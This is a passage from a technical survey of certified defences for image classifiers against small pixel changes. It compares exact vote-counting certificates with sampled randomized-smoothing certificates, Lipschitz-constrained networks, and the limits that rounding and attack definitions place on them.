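A radius of 40 allows an attacker to change six pixel values completely, or 63 values by 0.01 each.

At the same large α, the two methods turn votes into certificates in nearly the same way, so Levine and Feizi attribute the whole gain to a more accurate base classifier. At α = 18, the base classifier labels 56.9% of single copies correctly with varying widths and 46.1% with a fixed width. About half of the gain at radius 40 comes from giving the network both ends of each interval. Certified accuracy was 35.3% when the network received only the midpoint, which does not determine the width.

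The method also runs on ImageNet. In a test on 500 images, one network had a clean accuracy above 50% and certified many of the images to a radius close to 80.

#### Counting altered pixels

As p approaches 0, every change counts as 1, however small, so the size of an attack is the number of altered values. The function g equals 1/α for every non-zero difference, and the list of cases becomes very short. If α is a whole number, α copies are enough, with each pixel visible in exactly one of them. An attacker who alters k pixels can then change at most k votes, so the prediction cannot change if it leads by more than 2k votes.

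This is a deterministic version of randomized ablation, which shows the network a fresh random selection of pixels in each copy. It is much faster. On ImageNet, the slowest setting used 100 network runs and took 0.13 seconds per image on one graphics processor, whereas randomized ablation took 16 seconds on four. (Levine and Feizi note that differences in implementation must explain part of this.)

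The drawback is weaker certificates, particularly on ImageNet. The exact count assumes that every altered pixel affects a different copy. When each copy uses a new random set of pixels, several altered pixels often land in the same copy, which leaves more copies unaffected. If each copy shows 4% of the pixels, the deterministic method has 25 votes and can tolerate at most 12 altered pixels. With random selection, the chance that a copy contains none of k altered pixels is about 0.96ᵏ. This stays above one half up to k = 16, so a nearly unanimous vote can certify 16 altered pixels.

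### Why the construction stops at L1

The L2 norm is the square root of Σδᵢ², so the matching function would be g(z) = z²/α. This function is convex (its slope increases), and no mixture of interval widths can produce it.

A cut that separates black from white must fall between some pair of neighbouring levels, so the chance of separating black from white is at most the sum of the chances for all 255 neighbouring pairs. The squared distance between neighbouring levels is only 1/255², so these chances add up to at most 1/(255α). The L1 method allows black and white to be separated with a chance of 1/α. A base classifier that could tell black from white 255 times less often would learn almost nothing about the image.

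Converting L1 certificates to L2 doesn't help much either, because a change of L2 size r can have an L1 size of up to r√n for an image with n pixel values. An L1 radius of 4 therefore guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet.

For norms with p above 2, Yang and colleagues proved that if a certificate uses only the vote shares, the largest useful radius shrinks in proportion to n^(1/p − 1/2), where n is the number of pixel values in the image. This limit holds even if the vote shares are counted exactly. For the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any pixel value, the factor is 1/√n, so the limit is about seven times smaller for an ImageNet image than for a CIFAR-10 image.

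### Exact L2 certificates from the network itself

In 2022, Levine and Feizi left exact L2 certificates at ImageNet scale as an open problem. Researchers have since produced them using networks with a known Lipschitz constant instead of voting.

The constant of a whole network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the L2 constant is the matrix's largest singular value. Orthogonal matrices, such as rotations and reflections, preserve all L2 distances, so their constant is exactly 1. If every layer has a constant of 1, a gap d between the two highest scores gives an L2 radius of

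d/√2

The divisor is √2 rather than 2 because the constant limits all score changes jointly. If the input moves by r, the top score falls by a, and its rival rises by b, then a² + b² ≤ r², so a + b is at most √2·r.

An ordinary training step destroys orthogonality. Brau and colleagues sort the remedies into three groups. Some methods add a penalty for departing from orthogonality, which in practice makes the matrices only nearly orthogonal. Others train unconstrained parameters and use a formula to convert them into an orthogonal matrix. The rest change the training procedure so that the matrix stays orthogonal after each step.

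Early certificates of this kind covered small changes to small images. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l_2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, tested L2 radii from 36/255 to 108/255, or about 0.14 to 0.42. Their changes to the last layer raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.7 percentage points at a radius of 36/255. Their full method, which also rewards large margins during training, raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.8 points at 108/255.

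*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach up to ImageNet networks with one to two billion parameters. Most earlier systems had at most 32 million, and their gains levelled off quickly as they grew. LipNeXt belongs to the third group. Each training step is small, so a few matrix multiplications can approximate the move to the next orthogonal matrix, and a full correction once per pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

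LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. The network therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. At an L2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, it improved certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points over earlier networks of this type.

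The problem left open in 2022 therefore has a solution, but it does not work with every base classifier. Standard attention layers, for example, have no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. So vision transformers, which greatly improved patch certificates, are of little use here.

An exact theorem also does not guarantee correct software. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference program for one such method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on many of them. Errors often come from algorithms that approach the largest singular value from below. If such an algorithm stops early, the Lipschitz constant is too small and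 every certified radius is too large. LipNeXt trains with reduced numerical precision, so whether its constant is valid depends on the arithmetic throughout.

### Other exact methods for L1

The L2 norm of a change is never larger than its L1 norm, so every L2 certificate is also an L1 certificate of the same radius. An L2 network that certifies an image at radius 1 gives an exact L1 guarantee from one run, whereas splitting noise needs hundreds of runs. However, the L2 radii are often small. The CIFAR-10 networks that Singla and colleagues tested reached 0.42, while splitting noise certified 36.5% of images at an L1 radius of 4.

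A network could in principle limit its L1 sensitivity directly. Brau and colleagues' certificate for general norms becomes d/L for L1, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant with both inputs and scores measured in L1. But the only matrices that preserve all L1 distances are those that reorder the values and flip their signs. A layer restricted to such matrices cannot combine pixels, so the orthogonal designs that work for L2 have no useful L1 counterpart.

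Bound propagation can also handle an L1 attacker. An L1 change of size ε moves a weighted sum in the first layer by at most ε times the largest absolute weight. This gives a range for each unit, which the usual interval rules carry through the later layers. But each range is computed as if the attacker used the whole budget on that unit. For example, if two units copy different pixel values, the next layer adds them, and the budget is 1, the sum can change by at most 1, but interval arithmetic allows a change of 2. With many units, the excess becomes large. As with scattered pixels, interval bounds may well do better than voting when the images are digits and worse when they are photographs.

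### Using the limits on pixel values

Voracek and Hein's tighter L1 certificates rely on the limits on pixel values. They argue that a defender can assume these limits hold, because an image that violates them is trivial to detect.

A simplified calculation with the overlapping cubes of uniform noise, which is not Voracek and Hein's own formula, shows how the limits on pixel values can help. Changing a pixel value by |δᵢ| multiplies the overlap by 1 − |δᵢ|/(2λ), so for a fixed L1 budget the overlap is smallest when the attacker uses the whole budget on one value. Without the limits, λ = 2 and a budget of 2 would leave an overlap of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, and even a unanimous vote would be only just enough for a certificate. Because no pixel value can change by more than 1, the attacker has to change at least two values, and the overlap is at least (3/4)² ≈ 0.56. A gap of 0.875 between the top two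 vote shares is then enough.

The gain is larger at higher noise levels. At λ = 6.06, the standard rule cannot certify a radius above 6.06, while the same calculation with the range limit allows a radius of about 8.

This argument fails for the exact version of splitting noise, because the factors can be multiplied only if the noise is independent. Suppose λ = 1, so that the moving cut runs from 0 to 2, and two black pixels have offsets of 0 and 1. If the attacker turns both white, the first change shows in one half of the copies and the second in the other half, so every copy changes. With independent cuts, a quarter of the copies would stay the same, but there would be far too many copies to count. The improved certificates of Voracek and Hein are for randomized smoothing, so with sampled vote shares they hold only with high probability.

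### How far the certificates lie below measured robustness

Some networks that Levine and Feizi trained in 2022 as a baseline for fractional norms can certify images at Croce and Hein's usual attack budget of 12, where the original splitting-noise networks could certify none. The 2022 networks used fixed widths with λ as high as 15. Reversing the conversion at p = 1/2 recovers their L1 results, so a fractional radius of 150 becomes an L1 radius of √150, or about 12.2.

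At that radius, the best of these networks certified 15.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images, with a clean accuracy of 44.4%. The same network certified 26.4% at an L1 radius of 7.7 and 6.2% at 14.5. For 256-level images, its accuracy under the strongest attack with a budget of 12 is therefore between 15% and 44%, and an attack designed to target the vote could narrow that range.

Networks without certificates can score much higher under attack. Brau and colleagues put the best measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74%, for a network trained on 300 million generated images. That figure is not directly comparable with the L1 figures because it is for attacks that may change every pixel value slightly. A stronger attack could also still lower it.

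## Exact and probabilistic guarantees compared

Randomized smoothing usually runs with a failure probability α of 0.001 per image, while a complete count of the votes has no failure probability. In the experiments that compare the two directly, exact counting seems to help mostly because it permits a less conservative rule for turning votes into certificates, rather than because it removes the chance of failure.

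### Failure probability over many images

If a system certifies 10,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, with α at 0.001, up to ten of the certificates could be false on average. If each certificate independently had the full 0.001 chance of being false, the chance of at least one false certificate would be more than 99.99%. For 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 are true, α would have to be lowered to one in ten million.

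The actual number of false certificates is probably far below ten. Suppose certification at a fixed attack size requires a vote share above 0.75, and an image's true share is 0.70. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.005, so a false certificate would require a sampled share more than ten standard errors too high. Only images whose true share is just below the threshold have a risk near 0.001.

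If the procedure reports the largest radius it can support, the radius for any image could be too large, but an unlucky batch of samples usually makes it only slightly so. There may still be no successful attack within an overstated radius, because the proof assumes the worst possible base classifier.

When a certificate depends on several claims tested by sampling, the bounds on their failure probabilities add up. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed model to choose a noise level for each image and another to classify the image at that level. Its certificate requires both the noise level and the label to stay the same within the radius. If these claims fail with probabilities of at most α and β, the certificate fails with probability at most α + β, even if the failures are not independent. Each step therefore gets half of the permitted risk.

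Rerunning a failed randomized smoothing certification also raises the risk of a false certificate. If a user tries up to ten times with fresh noise, a borderline image has up to a 1% chance of getting one. A deterministic method that uses a complete count gives the same result on every run.

### The certified classifier and the deployed one

A sampled certificate applies to an ideal classifier that uses the true vote shares. The deployed program can only approximate this classifier by taking a vote among a limited number of noisy copies of the input, so it may return a different label even when the certificate is true.

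Yang and colleagues, for instance, choose the label by a vote over 64 noisy copies of the input. If the correct class has a 55% share over all possible noise and the only other class has 45%, the wrong class gets more of the 64 votes about 18% of the time. An attacker can make the shares this close within the certified radius, because the certificate guarantees only that the correct class's share over all possible noise stays above half.

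Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is close, to keep the risk of returning a wrong label below α. When an attacker perturbs a certified image, the total risk of a wrong label is at most 2α, because either the certificate or the prediction could be wrong.

Clean accuracy is also only an estimate for the ideal classifier. When Levine and Feizi reproduced the uniform-noise results, they counted an image as correct if the right class received the most votes among the 64 copies. They note that the resulting figure is inexact for the ideal classifier but is the true accuracy of the program someone would use.

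When the deployed program counts every vote, it is the same as the certified classifier. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed rule, so their guarantee also covers attacks whose size exactly equals the certified L1 radius.

### Two votes that sampling handles badly

If column smoothing uses 32 columns and a patch can affect 8 of them, the exact rule requires a lead of 16 votes, or 17 if the winner would lose a tie. The usual sampled rule assumes that a single rival holds all the other votes, so the winner's share must be above 0.5 + 8/32 = 0.75.

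Suppose the vote is 25 to 7. The complete count takes 32 runs and certifies the image. The winner's true share is 0.781, only 0.031 above the threshold, and sampling has to show that it exceeds the threshold. At 99.9% confidence, this takes about 1,700 samples by a simple normal approximation, or about 1,800 with the standard binomial bound. These figures assume that the sampled share equals the true one, but it will be lower in about half of all attempts. Succeeding 99% of the time takes about 5,400 samples.

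A classifier can be run on all 32 columns in a list, so sampling is unnecessary. When the list is too long to run in full, the certificate must be estimated from many samples and holds only with high probability.

Now suppose the winner has 20 votes and four other classes have 3 each. The lead is 17, so the exact rule certifies the image. If an attacker switches eight of the winner's votes to one rival, the winner still leads 12 to 11. Under the sampled rule, the winner needs a share above 0.75 but has only 0.625. More samples cannot raise the true share, so the procedure would issue a certificate only if it overestimated that share by chance.

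The loss in this case comes from the single-rival assumption. A sampled procedure could avoid that assumption by estimating every class's share and checking the gap directly. Levine and Feizi mention earlier methods that do this and note that the error grows with the number of classes because all the bounds must hold at once. With ten classes and a total failure probability of 0.001, a normal approximation gives about 8,500 samples for the vote of 20 to 3. That is many more than 32, but fewer than the 10,000 to 100,000 that randomized smoothing ordinarily uses.

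The usual sampled rule also limits L1 certificates, because it requires the top class to receive more than half of the votes. If the noise parameter λ is 6.06, the top class has 50% of the votes and the runner-up has 20%, the exact radius is about 1.8, but the sampled rule gives no certificate. Levine and Feizi note that this requirement creates a gap between clean and certified accuracy even at radii close to zero.

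### Exact and sampled votes in the same experiment

Levine and Feizi tested column smoothing with exact and sampled votes on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, for patches of 5 by 5 pixels. For the sampled version, they used 1,000 copies to pick the leading class and 10,000 to estimate its share, with 95% confidence instead of the stricter 99.9% that is usual. The table gives certified accuracy. In the last column, a window votes for every class whose score reaches a threshold, so it can vote for several classes or none.

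| Column width | Sampled | Exact, one vote per window | Exact, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.2% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 57.4% | 58.1% |
| 6 | 50.4% | 55.7% | 56.3% |
| 11 | 43.3% | 45.9% | 45.1% |

The best certified accuracy with sampling is 50.4%, at a width of 6. Exact counting raises it to 57.4%, and adding the threshold raises it to 58.1%, both at a width of 4.

Random sampling error can explain very little of the 7 points, which Levine and Feizi attribute to the absence of estimation error. With 32 columns, every true share is a multiple of 1/32, so a share above the threshold exceeds it by at least 0.031. With 10,000 samples, the lower confidence bound is less than 0.01 below the sampled share, so the procedure almost always detects the difference. Most of the lost images must therefore be like the one with 20 votes, which the sampled rule could not certify with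 any number of samples.

The differences between widths fit this explanation. Exact counting gains almost 13 points at a width of 1, where the votes are presumably spread over many classes. At a width of 11, a patch can affect 15 columns, so both rules require a nearly unanimous vote. Few votes then go to other classes, so the single-rival assumption makes little difference and exact counting gains less than 3 points.

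On MNIST, exact counting alone raised the best certified accuracy from 16.3% to 22.2%, and adding the threshold raised it to 53.2%. The usual sampled rule gains little from letting windows abstain, because it treats every abstention as a vote for the rival. It also cannot let a window vote for several classes, because the classes' shares could then add up to more than 1. A sampled rule with a separate bound for each class could allow both, but Levine and Feizi did not include one in this comparison.

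#### The L1 comparison

Their 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10 help to separate the effect of exact counting from that of the noise. Levine and Feizi compared three versions:

- uniform noise, with sampled votes,
- splitting noise with independent cuts, also with sampled votes,
- splitting noise with one moving cut, with every vote counted.

At the lowest noise level (λ about 0.26), uniform noise, sampled splitting noise and exact splitting noise performed almost equally, with uniform noise slightly ahead of the exact method when the networks had stability training. At medium noise levels, the two sampled methods performed alike and the exact method beat both, so Levine and Feizi attribute most of the gain there to exact counting. At high noise levels, the largest gap was between the two sampled methods, which Levine and Feizi attribute mostly to the way splitting noise represents hidden values.

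The exact version uses the same offsets in training and testing, while independent cuts form a new pattern each time. Some of the exact version's advantage in the test may come from this regularity.

Random sampling error again seems too small to matter much. With 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence, it shortens the L1 radius by at most about 0.06, even when λ is 6.06. The single-rival assumption can reduce a radius of 1.8 to zero, as in the example above. A better sampling-based rule might therefore close much of the gap at medium noise levels.

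### Running time

Column smoothing takes 32 runs of the network for a CIFAR-10 image, whereas randomized ablation takes 10,000 to 100,000. For L1 attacks at the highest noise level tested, Levine and Feizi measured 0.41 seconds per image for the exact method and 13.44 seconds for uniform noise on the same GPU model. The exact method was about 33 times faster, which is close to the 32-fold difference in network runs (3,091 versus 100,000).

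Whether exact certification is faster than sampling depends on how many copies of the input the model must classify. Block smoothing on a 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 possible blocks, so taking 10,000 samples would be faster than running them all. On data with 16 bits per value, the exact method for L1 attacks needs more than 100,000 runs once λ exceeds about 0.76. PatchCleanser, a masking defence, needs 666 runs for a certificate.

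Sampling also has an advantage when the user wants only a label. A sampled classifier can predict it from 64 or 100 noisy copies and use the large batch only for images that need a certificate. An exact vote over 3,091 copies can stop early only when the remaining votes cannot change the winner.

### The case for sampling

Relatively few extra samples can make the failure probability α very small. Reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million moves the confidence bound from about 3.1 to 4.8 standard errors away from the estimate. The number of samples grows with the square of this distance, so it increases by a factor of only about 2.4, from about 1,800 to 4,300 for the vote of 25 to 7. The chance of even one false certificate over 10,000 images is then at most 1%, so a bug in the certification program is probably a bigger concern than an unlucky sample.

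Better statistical methods can also reduce the computation. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Voracek (2024) that uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold however many samples are taken, so the procedure can stop as soon as the answer is clear. In Lin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it took 1.2 seconds per image instead of 9.8, with almost the same certified accuracy as standard randomized smoothing.

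The strongest reason to use sampling is that it works where counting every case is impossible, as with the Gaussian noise used to defend against L2 attacks or the roughly 4 × 10⁷³ pixel selections of randomized ablation on MNIST.

Networks with a known Lipschitz constant give exact L2 certificates, but with lower accuracy. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, certified 56.1% of ImageNet images correctly at an L2 radius of 0.14 by running an ordinary ResNet-50 on 2,000 noisy copies of each. The best published figure they list for an exact method at that radius is LipNeXt's 41.2%. LipNeXt needs only one run per image, and the networks also differ in design and size, so this comparison does not show how much accuracy is lost to exactness alone.

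Sampled L2 certificates are also improving. Larger radii require more noise, so any single noise level is a compromise. Sun and colleagues chose the level for each image, which improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a relative 16% to 20% over earlier methods of this kind at radii from 0.5 to 1. Their method takes about 60% more computation at inference than standard randomized smoothing.

Sampling is much less practical when the attacker alters the training data, because each vote has to come from a separately trained classifier. Levine and Feizi note that sampling would require a very large number of these classifiers. Their deterministic method uses a limited number and ensures that the altered data can affect only some of them.

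### Replacing the network runs with a formula

Laplace-bridged smoothing, the method behind Lin and colleagues' high L1 figures, estimates the effect of noise from the network's behaviour on the original image:

1. Run the network once and calculate how its internal features would respond to very small changes in the image.
2. Assume that the features respond in the same proportion to the full amount of noise. With Gaussian noise, the class scores then follow an approximately Gaussian distribution.
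3. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for sets of positive numbers that add up to 1.
4. Draw up to 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, calculate a lower confidence bound on the winner's share, and put it into the usual radius formula.

The fourth step is fast because it doesn't involve the network. Lin and colleagues report that uniform noise on CIFAR-10 gives certified accuracies of 85.0% at a radius of 1 and 81.0% at a radius of 3, the second being nearly twice the accuracy with exact splitting noise.

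These results would be remarkable if the certificates were valid, but the proofs do not cover the linear approximation in step 2. Lin and colleagues' proposition about the class scores assumes that approximation and shows only that the scores are approximately Gaussian. Their main theorem bounds the error from switching to a Dirichlet distribution in step 3, but both distributions in that theorem describe the linearized network. The confidence bound in step 4 accounts only for sampling from the Dirichlet distribution. None of these results bounds the difference between the real network's vote share and the calculated one.

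That difference could be large, because a linear approximation is reliable only for small changes. With σ at 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 28, while the largest L2 radius in Lin and colleagues' main comparison is 1. The radius formula is also valid only if the same base classifier votes on both the original and the attacked image. The method builds a new linear approximation around each image, so the certificate is not valid even for the linearized network.

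The published results suggest that the error is large. For networks trained without noise, standard randomized smoothing certified 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 0, while Laplace-bridged smoothing certified 85.4%. At this radius, both figures should measure how often the correct class gets more than half of the noisy votes. With 100,000 samples, random error in the vote share is about half a percentage point, so it cannot explain the difference. Lin and colleagues do not state that both methods used the same network, but their description of the experiment implies it.

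A likely explanation is that, in the linear approximation, the noise averages out and leaves the mean class scores unchanged. It can make the scores more variable but cannot push them consistently towards a wrong class, which often happens in a real network that was not trained on noisy images.

The L1 results show the same discrepancy. Direct sampling with uniform noise, again without noise training, certified only 10.4% of images at a radius of 1 and 9.1% at a radius of 3. Always predicting the same class would do about as well. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers Gaussian noise, so the L1 figures have even less theoretical support than the L2 ones.

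These percentages should not count as certified accuracy until someone bounds the linearization error. The method takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, but Voracek's procedure takes only 1.2 seconds and samples the real network.

### Certificates that hold on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues also want to avoid thousands of runs per image, but they state openly that their guarantee is weaker. Their proxy certificate replaces the full procedure with a quick test of the network's confidence:

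1. Collect a few hundred unlabeled images of the kind expected in use, and run the full certificate on each.
2. Add noise once to each image and record the network's score for the predicted class.
3. Choose a score threshold that few of the images without a full certificate can pass.
4. For each new image, add noise once and approve the prediction if its score is above the threshold.

In the main experiments, the guarantee is that on average at most 5% of future inputs are approved even though an attack has changed their label. An attack can also make the quick test more likely to approve an image, so the limit on the clean calibration images has to be stricter than 5%. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, the usual formula sets that limit at 2.7% for attacks with an L2 size of 0.14, 0.4% for 0.5, and 0.08% for 0.75.

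Zargarbashi and colleagues use between 200 and 500 calibration images, and their formula adds one failure as a safety margin, so the lowest failure rate that 500 images can establish is 1/501, or about 0.2%. This is why the standard version has no result at a radius of 0.75. A version with 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image reaches that radius. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, it approved 38.9% of images, compared with 59.8% for the full certificate.

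The table compares the options for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14.

| Method | Images approved | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full sampled certificate | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy, with the full certificate as a fallback | 72.4% | 829 on average |

The proxy needs only one run, but finding the label takes another 50. With the fallback, the system's approval rate is 2.3 percentage points higher than the full certificate's. The extra images are ones that the proxy approved and the full certificate would have rejected, so the higher rate reflects a weaker test.

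An α of 0.001 limits the risk separately for every image, however unusual, whereas the 5% limit applies to the average over images, so the risk for one class of objects may be much higher. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves 56% of them, up to 9% of its approvals could be wrong. For a particular set of calibration images, the error rate can exceed 5%; in one experiment it was 5.8%.

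Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot influence which clean images the system receives, so they exclude anyone who can look for a vulnerable image before attacking it. They suggest using proxies to audit large datasets, monitor robustness, or decide which inputs need the full certificate. Those seem sensible uses, but a door lock or a passport gate needs a guarantee for each image it receives.

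An exact certificate could replace the sampled one during calibration, but the proxy's guarantee would still hold only on average. The proxy would also save little computation for column smoothing on CIFAR-10, where a complete count needs only 32 runs. Zargarbashi and colleagues' main experiments cover L2 attacks and edits to text, so they do not show how well proxies work for patches or L1 attacks.

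### Rounding and reproducibility

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction is done first. Graphics processors divide long sums among many units, and the order can change with the hardware, the number of images in a batch, or from one run to the next.

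The vote-count proof works for any base classifier, including one with rounding errors, as long as the same input always gets the same label. Results that vary between runs break this condition. For example, if two classes are almost tied in a window outside the patch, adding the same numbers in a different order could switch that window's vote.

In the vote of 25 to 7 for "dog" over "cat", the worst attack leaves "dog" ahead by 17 to 15. If rounding switches one more vote, the count is 16 to 16 and "cat" wins the tie, so the certificate is false even though the counting argument is correct. Masking defences are also vulnerable to rounding, because their proofs assume that the clean and attacked images get the same label once the patch is hidden.

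An operator could fix the hardware, software and batch size, or treat every window with a nearly tied score as attacker-controlled. The second option is safer but certifies fewer images. Nobody seems to have measured how often switches between nearly tied classes affect patch or L1 certificates.

Sampled certificates cope better than deterministic ones with a base classifier whose labels vary at random, since their proofs allow this provided that the same noisy input always has the same probability of each label. However, sampled certificates depend on the noise having the right distribution, and Voráček and Hein showed that floating-point rounding of Gaussian noise can produce false certificates.

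The attacker must also be unable to predict the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues, for example, assume the attacker knows everything about the network but not the random numbers used for the test. An attacker who knew these numbers could design an attack against those particular noisy copies without having to change the true vote.

Splitting noise doesn't need such secrecy, but its offsets must stay fixed because changing them creates a different classifier. Levine and Feizi generate them with a NumPy routine that gives identical numbers on all platforms. The cuts also lie half a level away from the pixel values, so rounding is unlikely to move a value across a cut.

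### Attacks outside the bound and stable mistakes

Both kinds of guarantee cover only the attacks in their definition, and even a practically invisible change can fall outside it. For example, brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by one step out of 255 has an L1 size of 12, about twice the largest radius that Levine and Feizi's original splitting-noise networks could certify. The same change to a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image has an L1 size of 590.

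Levine and Feizi warn that provable guarantees may make users overconfident in machine learning systems. A certificate can protect a wrong answer, as Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet results show. At an L2 radius of 0.14, 70.1% of images had a sampled certificate, but only 56.1% had both a certificate and the correct label. One in five certificates was therefore for a wrong label, and counting every vote exactly would not have corrected those labels. At a radius of 0.75, fewer images had certificates, and only about one in ten of those had a wrong label.
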